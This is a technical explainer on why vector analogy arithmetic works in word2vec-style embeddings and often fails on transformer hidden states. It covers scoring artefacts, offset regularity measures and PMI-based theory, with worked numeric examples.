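# Linear semantic structure in language model activations and why vector analogy arithmetic fails

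## Word vectors, hidden states and the analogy test

A word vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a word. Training on large amounts of text sets the numbers so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. In some collections of word vectors, the differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for Greece from the vector for Athens and adding the vector for China gives a result close to the vector for Beijing. This calculation, called analogy arithmetic, became famous in 2013. Researchers have since tried it on the internal vectors of large language models, where it often fails. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested it on Llama-2-7b, an openly available model from Meta, and got the right word 47% of the time using the model's unmodified vectors.

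### Vectors, angles and directions

Two numbers describe an arrow on a sheet of paper, and three hundred numbers describe an arrow in a space of three hundred dimensions. Nobody can picture the second arrow, but the rules for adding, subtracting and measuring angles stay the same. The usual way to compare two word vectors u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) and |u| is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on length, so doubling a vector doesn't change it. Another measure is the straight-line distance between the tips of the vectors, which sometimes gives a different nearest word.

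A direction encodes a property when moving along it changes that property and little else. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) illustrates this with a plane where height gives a verb's grammatical number and horizontal position gives the verb itself, so "walk" and "walks" sit one above the other. In a real model, the direction for a property rarely lines up with a single entry of the vector. Researchers therefore fit a weighted sum of all the entries, w · h, whose value separates vectors that have the property from those that lack it. They call the fitted weights w a linear probe.

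### From animal names to word2vec

The parallelogram model of analogy is older than word vectors. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed that people answer "A is to B as C is to what?" by finding a point in a mental space. The ideal answer lies at C + B - A, which is as far from C, and in the same direction, as B is from A, so the four points form a parallelogram. They worked with 30 mammals that the psychologist Nancy Henley had placed in a three-dimensional space using people's ratings of how different each pair of animals was.

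Thirty-five students ranked four candidate animals for each of 30 problems, such as rat : pig :: goat : ?. The animal closest to the ideal point received 70.9% of the first choices, and the most distant one received fewer than 5%. The coordinates of this space came only from judged similarity between animals, so there was no obvious way for the spelling of a word like "goat" to affect them.

Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) recount in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* that the idea then saw only a handful of applications for about forty years, until word vectors revived it. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took vectors from a recurrent neural network, a language model that processes text one word at a time, and assumed that all pairs of words in a given relation differ by the same vector. Because there might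 be no word exactly at the computed point, they picked the word with the highest cosine similarity to it.

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced word2vec, which makes word vectors with much less computation than earlier methods, in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. One of its two versions, skip-gram, adjusts each word's vector to make it better at predicting the words up to ten positions away on either side in a text. The program receives each word as an entry in a vocabulary, with no information about its letters or endings. To test the vectors, the team wrote 19,544 analogy questions about capitals, currencies, family words, plurals, past tenses and other relations. Later that year, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) plotted such vectors for countries and their capitals in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*,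 and noted that the training had included no explicit information about what a capital city is.

An analogy question has the form a : a* :: b : ?, which reads "a is to a* as b is to what?". For Greece : Athens :: China : ?, a is Greece, a* is Athens and b is China. The program computes

q = a* - a + b

and returns the word whose vector is nearest to q, normally by cosine similarity. The correct answer is b*, here Beijing. The three words that enter the calculation are the operands, and the usual scoring does not accept them as answers.

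The difference a* - a is the offset of the pair. If Athens - Greece exactly equals Beijing - China, the four words form a parallelogram and q = (b* - b) + b = b*, the vector for Beijing. In real word vectors, the offsets are approximately equal at best, and how close they are depends on the questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014 with a reported accuracy of 75% on one analogy test and less than 30% on a larger one.

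### What a transformer holds for a word

Word2vec gives every word in its vocabulary exactly one vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. A transformer, the design behind current large language models, computes new vectors for each text.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, such as short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. A lookup table gives each token a starting vector, called the input token embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state, and it is "raw" until someone transforms it. In Llama-2-7b, a hidden state has 4,096 entries. The word "Athens" therefore has a separate vector for each sentence it appears in, each layer and each of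 its tokens, rather than a single fixed vector.

Each layer contains many attention heads, small components that move information between positions. In models such as Llama, a head assigns weights only to its own position and earlier ones, reads part of their hidden states in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the hidden state at its own position. The part it reads depends on the head, with some heads copying the meaning of an earlier word and others copying its literal tokens.

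All of this serves one task, the prediction of the next token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the last step as

Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the vector that the model has computed for the text x, γ(y) is a vector for the candidate token y, and ∝ means "proportional to". The larger the dot product, the more probable the token. Training improves these probabilities, and vectors that add up neatly are no part of its goal.

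A language model needs more information than a word's meaning to predict text well. Feucht and colleagues use the example of "boat". A boat floats on water, runs on sails or an engine and carries people. The word "boat" is also English, lower case and a singular noun, and it starts with b and rhymes with "coat". A model can use these facts about the word itself to continue a poem, a word list or a sentence that needs a matching verb, so it is useful for its hidden states to encode them. The surface form of a word is how it is written, meaning its letters, capitalisation, endings and division into tokens.

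Repeating the 2013 experiment on a transformer requires deciding which vector to use. The table of input token embeddings resembles word2vec in holding one fixed vector per entry, but its entries are tokens, and many words are longer than a token. *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026) gives the examples of "patrolling", which splits into "pat" and "rolling", and "northeastern", which splits into four fragments that have little to do with direction. A bigger vocabulary would not solve this, since "New York City" would still be three words for one place. Mikolov and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving multi-word names out of their analogy questions. The follow-up work on phrases replaced names like "New York Times" with a single unit before training, which can't be done for a language model that is already trained.

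The common solution is to take the hidden state at the word's last token. Attention heads can't use later tokens, so the state at "pat" cannot contain anything about the "rolling" that follows. The last token is the first position where the whole word is available. There is also evidence that models assemble the word there, a process called detokenization. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) lists eight earlier studies, five on the recall of facts and three on classification, that found information about a whole name or phrase at its end.

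Every word still needs the same context, because an isolated word can be ambiguous. For the capital-city questions, Feucht and colleagues put "She travelled to" before every country and every city, ran each phrase through the model separately, and saved the hidden state at the last token from a chosen layer. The rest of the procedure is the same as in 2013, with hidden states in place of word vectors.

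### Three claims about linear structure

Saying that a model represents capital cities "linearly" could mean any of three things. They are easy to confuse, and most of the argument over analogy arithmetic depends on distinguishing them.

The weakest claim is that a property can be read out linearly, meaning that some weighted sum of a hidden state's entries distinguishes, for example, capitals from other words. Plenty of evidence supports claims of this type, although the choice of property matters. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes on its hidden states were 62 to 75% accurate at classifying pieces as black or white, but 99% accurate at classifying them as "my piece" or "your piece".

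A stronger claim is that the same vector offset relates every country to its capital. The third claim is that the nearest neighbour of q is the right word. Whether this holds depends partly on words that do not appear in the question, because any of them could lie closer to q than the right word does.

An invented example with two numbers per word shows how the first claim can hold while the other two fail.

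| Word | First number | Second number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | 0 | 1 |
| Athens | 1 | 4 |
| China | 0 | 3 |
| Beijing | 1 | 2 |
| Tokyo | 1 | 7 |

The first number separates capitals from countries without error, so a linear probe for "is a capital" would score 100%. But the offsets differ. Athens - Greece is (1, 3), while Beijing - China is (1, -1). The analogy arithmetic gives q = Athens - Greece + China = (1, 4) - (0, 1) + (0, 3) = (1, 6). Tokyo is at a distance of 1 from q and Beijing at a distance of 4. Tokyo also has the higher cosine similarity, 1.00 against 0.96, so both measures give the wrong capital despite the perfect linear separation.

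The analogy can fail even when the offsets are nearly parallel. Replacing each 1 in the first column with 100 changes the two offsets to (100, 3) and (100, -1), which have a cosine similarity above 0.99, but Tokyo is still closer to q than Beijing is. Something similar can happen in real vectors. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) notes that training may gather country names in one region of the space and capitals in another. The offsets then look parallel simply because they all run from the first region to the second. They would look about as parallel if the countries were paired with the wrong capitals.

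The test can also give the correct answer when the vectors don't form a parallelogram. Removing Tokyo from the original table and excluding the operands leaves Beijing as the only candidate, so the test returns it. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of a constant offset when there are few candidates.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) express the difference mathematically in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose an invertible matrix A stretches and skews the whole space, so that each state h becomes Ah. Each offset v then becomes Av, and equal offsets remain equal. A probe w must instead be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A to give the same readings as before. Neither the equality of offsets nor the probe's readings depend on angles, but cosine similarity does, so skewing the space changes it. If the offsets are exactly equal, this does not affect the analogy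 test, because q coincides with b*. If they are only approximately equal, the choice of similarity measure can determine which word is closest to q.

So a failed analogy is weak evidence that no direction for capitals exists. In the table, the analogy failed because of the second number, which could represent anything that varies from word to word and is unrelated to the relation. Feucht suggests that one such property is a word's first letter. In this sketch, Greece, Athens, China and Beijing form a parallelogram on a "semantic plane", but a "first letter axis" pointing out of the plane separates the four words.

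The surface-form interference hypothesis is that hidden states hold so much information about how words are written that this information pushes q away from the right answer in analogies about meaning. It is a narrower version of what Feucht and colleagues proposed for Llama-2-7b. If the hypothesis is correct, the same arithmetic should work much better on the part of each hidden state that carries meaning.

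## How the analogy test decides that an answer is right

Testing this prediction requires comparing accuracy figures, which depend on both the vectors and the scoring rules. The usual rules can count an answer as right even when the arithmetic fails.

### From q to an accuracy figure

To score a question, a program first computes q, usually after scaling every word vector to length 1. It then measures the cosine similarity between q and every word on a list of candidates, often the whole vocabulary. Next it removes the three operands from the list, a step called operand exclusion. Finally, it takes the remaining word with the highest similarity and counts a hit if that word is b*. Accuracy is the share of questions that produce a hit, and a miss gets no partial credit, however close b* ranks to the top.

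Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named this method 3CosAdd and showed that it has an equivalent form without q. When all word vectors have length 1, the dot product of two of them is their cosine similarity. The length of q is the same for every candidate x, so it has no effect on the ranking. Sorting the candidates by cos(x, q) therefore gives the same order as sorting them by

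cos(x, b) - cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

The best answer is a word similar to b and a* and dissimilar to a. Because the score adds the three terms, one large similarity can outweigh the other two. Levy and Goldberg give the example London : England :: Baghdad : ?, where the right answer is Iraq. The table shows the similarities for vectors whose entries measure how strongly a word is associated with each word that appears near it in Wikipedia.

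| Candidate x | cos(x, Baghdad) | cos(x, London) | cos(x, England) | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosul | 0.244 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.206 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

Because Iraq and England are both countries, Iraq is more similar to England than Mosul is, but only by 0.018. Mosul is more similar to Baghdad than Iraq is, by 0.038, so 3CosAdd returns Mosul. The method made the same mistake with word2vec vectors.

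Their alternative, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides the similarities:

cos(x, b) cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. For vectors that can have negative similarities, the method first replaces each cosine with (cos + 1)/2. Multiplying makes the ratio between similarities matter, and Iraq's similarity to England is about 1.6 times Mosul's, enough to put Iraq first. On the 2013 analogy questions, 3CosMul raised accuracy from 62.7% to 66.7% for word2vec vectors and from 45.1% to 68.2% for the co-occurrence vectors. The vectors did not change, so the 23-point gain came entirely from the scoring formula.

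Even with 3CosMul, the wrong answers were often the same few words. On questions that ask for a city's state, word2vec vectors produced "Fresno", a city in California, 82 times. Wrong words that came up at least ten times in the same relation accounted for 39% of word2vec's errors.

### What happens without operand exclusion

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, examined how much of 3CosAdd's success comes from the offsets, using the 14 relations of the 2013 questions and several sets of word2vec vectors. With the operands excluded as answers, overall accuracy on the main set of vectors was 60%. In Athens : Greece :: Beijing : ?, for example, b is Beijing and a* is Greece. When he allowed the operands as answers, the word nearest to q was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%, which leaves about 2% for all other words.

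Linzen points out that a rule built into the program to exclude those words is not evidence of how the vectors are arranged, though he accepts that a person solving the question would exclude them too.

He also tried simpler methods that ignore some of the operands. Returning the nearest neighbour of b, without using a or a*, got 70% of the plural questions right. This works without any information about plurals, as long as "bananas" is the closest word to "banana". Subtracting the offset from b instead of adding it still got 45% of the plural questions right. Across all relations, the nearest neighbour of b was correct 24% of the time, and the nearest word to a* + b was correct 31% of the time. The full arithmetic did better than these baselines on every relation, so the offsets contribute something, but the margin varied widely.

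Ranking vectors by accuracy can also be misleading. Vectors trained with a window of two words on either side scored 53% overall, while those trained with a window of ten scored 58%. But the vectors from the smaller window beat the nearest-neighbour method by 42 points, while those from the larger window beat it by 33, so the less accurate vectors gave more evidence of consistent offsets.

He also reversed the questions as a check. The originals run from capital to country, and the reversed ones run from country to capital, as in Greece : Athens :: China : ?. Both directions use the same offset with the opposite sign, and the straight-line distance between the computed point and the right answer is the length of a* - a + b - b* either way. Accuracy would therefore not change if the test measured only the offsets.

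Accuracy fell by 11 points on average. It dropped from 90% to 53% for common capitals and from 69% to 17% for US cities and their states. Much of the second drop is probably because a state has many cities, but this doesn't explain the first, since a country normally has one capital. Across relations, the change in accuracy correlated strongly (r = 0.72) with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline, which suggests that the words surrounding the target accounted for much of the change.

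### The 60-degree condition

A short calculation explains why b is so hard to beat. Write o_a for the offset a* - a and o_b for the offset b* - b, so that q = b + o_a. With vectors of length 1, b* scores higher than b if q · b* is greater than q · b. Moving everything to one side gives

q · (b* - b) = (b + o_a) · o_b = b · o_b + o_a · o_b > 0

The first term, b · o_b, equals b · b* - 1. The squared length of o_b is |o_b|² = 2 - 2(b · b*), so b · o_b is exactly -|o_b|²/2. The condition becomes

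o_a · o_b > |o_b|² / 2

For q to be closer to b* than to b, the first pair's offset, o_a, must cover more than half the distance from b to b*, measured along the line between them. If o_a and the second pair's offset, o_b, have the same length and the angle between them is θ, this condition reduces to cos θ > 1/2, which means an angle below 60 degrees. If o_a is shorter than o_b, the angle must be smaller, and if o_a is half as long as o_b or less, no angle satisfies the condition.

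The following invented vectors have three entries and length 1. Only a* differs between the two cases, and all the offsets have the same length.

| | Passing case | Failing case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| a* | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) |
| b | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| b* | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| o_a · o_b (must exceed 0.4) | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Angle between offsets | 37° | 66° |
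| q | (1, 0.8, -0.4) | (1.48, 0.64, -0.4) |
| cos(q, b*) | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| cos(q, b) | 0.75 | 0.89 |

In the failing case, b is closer to q than b* is. Operand exclusion removes b, so b* counts as correct if no other remaining word is closer to q. The standard test would therefore score both cases the same. Meeting the condition does not guarantee a hit, because it compares b* only with b, and another word may be closer to q.

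The angle between two real offsets of the same relation is usually well above 60 degrees. *Analogies minus analogy test* reports the average cosine between two such offsets in word2vec vectors, using the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The average was 0.295 (73 degrees) for inflections such as student : students, and 0.198 (79 degrees) for encyclopedic facts such as capitals. The typical question therefore resembles the failing case, which is consistent with Linzen's 93%.

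The cause is disputed. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, suggested that a* - a is usually too small to move q away from b. *Analogies minus analogy test* rejects this explanation because the offsets it measured were about as long as the word vectors. Since o_b leads from b to b*, o_a, which has a similar length, would also be long enough if it pointed the same way. On this account, q moves far from b, but into a region with so few words that b is still the nearest.

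### Closeness between the words

Whichever explanation is right, accuracy on the test falls as the distance between b and b* grows. Rogers and colleagues found this when they ran the 98,000 BATS questions on GloVe vectors, and word2vec vectors showed the same trend. In nearly 40% of the questions answered correctly with GloVe vectors, b* was among the ten nearest neighbours of b.

The analogy test favours relations between words whose vectors are close together. "Student" and "students" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors are close. "Govern" and "government" are different parts of speech and appear in different kinds of sentences, so their vectors are probably further apart. Each word takes part in many relations, so no set of vectors can keep every related pair close. Rogers and colleagues conclude that a test score partly reflects which relations the test's creators chose.

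Distance does not account for every error. In another set of ten questions, b was always "marry" and b* always "remarry", and only the first pair changed. The pair apply : reapply led to "remarry". With acquire : reacquire the answer was "fiancée", with tell : retell "betrothed", and with adjust : readjust "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same every time, so the offsets of the first pairs must have differed. The margins were small. In the tell : retell question, "betrothed" had a similarity of 0.51 to q and "remarry" had 0.49.

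Operand exclusion can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. For snow : white :: sugar : ?, the right answer is "white", which is excluded because it is already an operand. The same problem affects questions about languages, since several countries can share a language.

A method called LRCos shows that 3CosAdd can miss information that the vectors contain. LRCos trains a classifier on examples of the target class, such as words for women. For "king", it picks a word that is close to "king" and that the classifier puts in this class. Rogers and colleagues found LRCos much more accurate than 3CosAdd on the same vectors, and equally accurate whether or not the operands were allowed as answers. However, it has the advantage of using many examples, while 3CosAdd uses one pair, and it works only for relations whose answers form a coherent class. Like 3CosAdd, it was more accurate when b*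 was close to b.

### Measuring the offsets directly

*Analogies minus analogy test* splits the 3CosAdd score into parts to separate closeness from regularity. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the similarity between q and the right answer is proportional to

b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

The first term measures how similar b and b* are. The second measures whether the two offsets agree, which is what the test is supposed to detect. The third is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. For word2vec vectors on BATS, the first term was large, while the second was positive but almost always smaller. A high score can therefore come mostly from the similarity between b and b*, such as China and Beijing.

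The paper proposes two measures that use only the offsets. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation, which was 0.295 for inflections. The pairing consistency score discounts parallelism that comes only from the gap between two regions of the vector space, such as those for countries and capitals. To calculate it, the team shuffled the second words of the pairs, so that Greece might go with Beijing. The score is the probability that two offsets from true pairs are more parallel than two from shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means that the correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 means that true offsets are always more parallel.

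The results for word2vec vectors were as follows.

| Type of relation | Accuracy, operands excluded | Accuracy, operands allowed | Offset concentration | Offset concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflections (student : students) | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derived words (bake : baker) | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
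| Encyclopedic facts (Athens : Greece) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meanings (sofa : couch) | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflections have real regularity by this measure. For encyclopedic facts, shuffling the pairs barely reduced the concentration, so most of the apparent parallelism came from the two classes of words rather than from who belongs with whom. Their accuracy was nevertheless higher than that of derived words, which had the more consistent pairing. A passed test, then, need not mean that a regular offset is present. (Allowing the operands slightly raised the accuracy for encyclopedic facts, probably because of questions like the one about sugar, where an operand is the correct answer.)

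Conversely, word vectors can fail the analogy test even when they are regular. Numberbatch is a set of word vectors that draws on a database of general knowledge. On inflections it had an accuracy of only 36.0%, against 68.6% for word2vec, but its pairing consistency was 0.924, the highest of the six sets compared.

The comparison also included the input token embeddings of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. They had the highest accuracy of any set on derived words, at 35.9%, and a pairing consistency of 0.732. On encyclopedic facts, their accuracy was 1.4% and their pairing consistency was 0.513, hardly better than chance, so they did poorly on the better measure too. But these vectors have not passed through any layer, so they are poor evidence about hidden states. Pairing consistency also relies on cosines, so a large component unrelated to the relation could mask a regular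 offset there too.

### Which words are candidates

The list of candidates can change an accuracy figure as much as operand exclusion does. The 506 common-capital questions in the 2013 set use 23 countries and their capitals. If only these 46 words are candidates, 43 remain after operand exclusion, and a random guess is right 2.3% of the time. When the question asks for a capital, vectors that only distinguish capitals from countries narrow the choice to 22 capitals, and a guess is right 4.5% of the time. With the 189,533-term vocabulary that Levy and Goldberg used, a random guess would almost never be right.

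A short candidate list also removes wrong answers that score highly. In the Baghdad example, Mosul scored higher than Iraq. A list of only countries and national capitals would exclude Mosul, and the same vectors could then produce Iraq. Readers therefore need to know which candidates were allowed and how many of the errors were operands to interpret the 47% that Feucht and colleagues reported for raw states in Llama-2-7b.

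The choice of candidate list can reverse the ranking of two methods. Levy and Goldberg compared 3CosAdd with PairDirection, which picks the x for which x - b is most nearly parallel to a* - a, however far x is from b. With the whole vocabulary as candidates, PairDirection answered 14.5% of the 2013 questions correctly, against 62.7% for 3CosAdd. For man : woman :: king : ?, PairDirection tends to find words for women that have nothing to do with royalty. On another test, which supplies a few dozen related word pairs to rank, PairDirection had the higher accuracy, 44.8% against 38.5%. Those candidates are already close in meaning, so direction is the main way to tell them apart.

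In *Sentence Analogies*, Zhu and de Melo (2020) tested vectors for whole sentences and found that choosing from a short list of candidate answers is not always easy. They built many of the sentences, such as "I've never been to Amman" and "I've never been to Jordan", from the 2013 word questions. Averaging the GloVe vectors of a sentence's words gave the right answer 82% of the time with operand exclusion and 41% without it. For BERT-Base, a transformer from Google, the figures were 65% and 15%, so word2vec is not the only model whose results depend on operand exclusion.

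The next questions tested entailment, where the second sentence of each pair follows from the first. Each question had one correct candidate and several distractors, which were copies of the correct sentence with words missing, masked or reordered, or with "not" added. The GloVe averages now scored 1.4%, well below chance for a list of about six candidates. Replacing a word or two with a meaningless mask barely changes an average, so an altered copy was often the closest candidate.

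In *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) distinguish between choosing an answer from a list and finding one among all words. In the second task, many words may be correct to varying degrees. Rogers and colleagues give the example trout : river :: lion : ?, where "den", "savanna" and "zoo" are all defensible. BATS accepts several answers to some questions, but no list covers every defensible answer. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by having people compare over 5,000 pairs of word pairs, which gives degrees of similarity instead of a single right answer.

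## Why some relations form parallelograms and others cannot

Inflections have more regular offsets than relations of meaning such as sofa : couch, partly because of the training text and partly because some relations cannot have a constant offset in any set of vectors. Scoring rules do not explain the difference, since the pairing consistency score does not depend on them.

### From word counts to vectors

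Word2vec and GloVe both learn from co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear within a few words of each other. Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, so "the" co-occurs with nearly everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the actual rate with the rate that chance would produce:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of x and y, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each word separately. If x and y appear together as often as they would by chance, their PMI is 0. If they appear together eight times as often as that, their PMI is log 8, or about 2.1. The PMIs of all pairs form a table, in which the row for "king" holds the PMI of "king" with each word in the vocabulary.

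Word2vec never builds this table, but its training leads to something close to it. The skip-gram version gives every word two vectors, a word vector w for its role as the central word and a context vector c for its role as a neighbour. For each real pair of neighbours in the text, the program draws k random pairs. It then adjusts the vectors to make the dot product w · c high for real pairs and low for random ones. In a second paper from 2014, Levy and Goldberg proved that the best possible vectors for this task satisfy

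w_x · c_y = PMI(x, y) - log k

Multiplying all the word vectors by all the context vectors therefore reproduces the PMI table, shifted by a constant. This is called factorising the table. GloVe fits each dot product to the logarithm of the co-occurrence count minus one adjustable number for each of the two words. If those numbers equal the words' log frequencies, the result is again PMI shifted by a constant. Both factorisations are approximate, since a few hundred numbers cannot fully reproduce a row with 100,000 entries.

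The logarithm turns ratios into differences. Suppose that "he" is five times as likely to appear near "king" as near "queen", and five times as likely to appear near "man" as near "woman". The PMI of "he" with "king" then exceeds its PMI with "queen" by log 5, and its PMI with "man" exceeds its PMI with "woman" by the same amount. If the two ratios agree for every word in the vocabulary, the table rows for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form a parallelogram.

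### Conditions for an exact parallelogram

The team behind GloVe conjectured that these ratios explain analogy arithmetic, and Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved it for word2vec vectors that factorise the table without error. The condition is that, for every word w,

p(w | a) / p(w | a*) = p(w | b) / p(w | b*)

Taking logarithms and replacing each PMI with a dot product turns this into c_w · [(a - a*) - (b - b*)] = 0. If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector has a dot product of 0 with all of them, so the two offsets must be equal. The steps also work in reverse, so equal offsets imply equal ratios.

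Their main theorem uses a different quantity, the co-occurrence shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

In plain words, both pairs in an analogy must be equally strongly associated, the two first words must be as strongly associated as the two second words, and the four vectors must lie in one plane. In symbols, the first two conditions are

csPMI(a, a*) = csPMI(b, b*) and csPMI(a, b) = csPMI(a*, b*)

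These are statements about the lengths of the sides. The squared distance between two vectors is x · x + y · y - 2(x · y). Assume that each context vector is its word vector multiplied by the same positive number λ, and that every word has the same probability r of appearing near another occurrence of itself. Substituting the PMI values then gives

λ |x - y|² = 2 log r - csPMI(x, y)

Equal csPMI therefore means equal distance, and a parallelogram has opposite sides of equal length. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) objected to an earlier version of the proof because equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. The current version requires the four points to lie in one plane. However, the points a = (0, 0), a* = (1, 1), b = (2, 1) and b* = (3, 0) meet all the conditions without forming a parallelogram, since their offsets are (1, 1) and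 (1, -1). So the csPMI conditions are necessary but not quite sufficient, while the ratio condition is both.

The assumption about context vectors is also doubtful. Allen and Hospedales point out that context vectors can equal word vectors only if the PMI table has no negative eigenvalues, but tables from real text have some. Scaling by λ doesn't avoid this problem. On Wikipedia, the correlation between the squared distance and negative csPMI was 0.50, so the formula describes a real but loose tendency.

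The theorem is better at predicting which relations will work. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much csPMI varied across the word pairs in each relation in the 2013 questions. Across the 14 relations, those with higher variance tended to have lower accuracy (r = -0.70). Five of the relations illustrate the pattern.

| Relation | Median co-occurrences per pair | csPMI variance | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
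| Common capitals | 3,436.5 | 0.35 | 95.4% |
| Plurals | 342.5 | 0.59 | 87.7% |
| US city and state | 4,483 | 2.98 | 74.4% |
| Opposites | 49 | 3.00 | 55.4% |
| Currencies | 19 | 4.01 | 9.2% |

Rare pairs could produce this correlation even if the relations themselves did not differ. A country and its currency appear together so seldom that a few extra mentions change their csPMI, and word2vec also factorises rare pairs less accurately. But frequency cannot be the only cause, because US cities and their states co-occur more often than any other pairs in the test and still vary widely. Words with several meanings also cause trouble because co-occurrence counts mix their senses together, as happens with all four words in open : closed :: high : low.

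### Counting the errors

Allen and Hospedales don't assume that word and context vectors are equal. They define two sets of words as paraphrases if the same words tend to appear around them. For man : king :: woman : queen, the sets are {king, woman} and {queen, man}. If these are paraphrases, text that contains both "king" and "woman" should have much the same vocabulary as text that contains both "queen" and "man".

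For each context word c, they identify three sources of error:

- The paraphrase error e is log [ p(c | queen, man) / p(c | king, woman) ]. It is 0 if c is equally likely around either set.
- The conditional dependence d of the first set is log [ p(king, woman | c) / (p(king | c) p(woman | c)) ]. It is 0 if "king" and "woman" appear independently of each other near c.
- The mutual dependence m of the first set is log [ p(king, woman) / (p(king) p(woman)) ]. It is 0 if the two words appear independently in the text as a whole.

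Writing d' and m' for the same quantities in {queen, man}, the PMI values with c satisfy

PMI(queen) = PMI(king) - PMI(man) + PMI(woman) + e + (d - d') - (m - m')

The dependence terms cancel when the two sets have similar dependence, so they do not have to be small. The constant log k from word2vec also cancels, because the arithmetic adds as many words as it subtracts.

This equation is an identity. It holds for any four words, including unrelated ones, so it explains analogy arithmetic only if the errors are small for real analogies. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, a 2021 reply, tested this and found that word2vec vectors are to some degree a linear function of the PMI table, as the theory requires, but that the paraphrase error is very large even for analogies that pass the standard test. Those analogies must pass the test for some other reason. The other terms may cancel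 the paraphrase error, compression to a few hundred dimensions may remove it, or the offsets may be unequal and the analogies may pass anyway.

### Words as bundles of attributes

Neither proof explains why the ratios would agree. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the agreement from a simple model of language. Each word is a list of binary attributes, such as royal or not royal and female or male, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, each attribute has a strength s between 0 and 1. The rate at which two words would appear together by chance is multiplied by 1 + s if they share the attribute's value and by 1 - s if they differ. The factors for different attributes multiply.

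In an example vocabulary of four words, royalty has a strength of 0.6 and gender a strength of 0.2. "Man" and "woman" are both non-royal but differ in gender, so they co-occur at 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times the chance rate. The table below gives the rates for all pairs.

| | man | woman | king | queen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| man | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| woman | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
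| king | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| queen | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

Dividing the row for "king" by the row for "man" gives (1/4, 1/4, 4, 4), and dividing "queen" by "woman" gives the same numbers. This satisfies the ratio condition, so the logarithms of the rows form a parallelogram. The rows themselves do not, because king - man is (-1.44, -0.96, 1.44, 0.96), while queen - woman is (-0.96, -1.44, 0.96, 1.44).

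The model gets word vectors by breaking the table into patterns. Each pattern (an eigenvector) gives every word a score, and the pattern's eigenvalue measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. A word's vector lists its scores on the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of that pattern's eigenvalue. The raw table above has four patterns.

| | Shared by all | Royalty | Gender | Royalty × gender |
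| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eigenvalue | 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| man | 1 | -0.77 | -0.45 | 0.35 |
| woman | 1 | -0.77 | 0.45 | -0.35 |
| king | 1 | 0.77 | -0.45 | -0.35 |
| queen | 1 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

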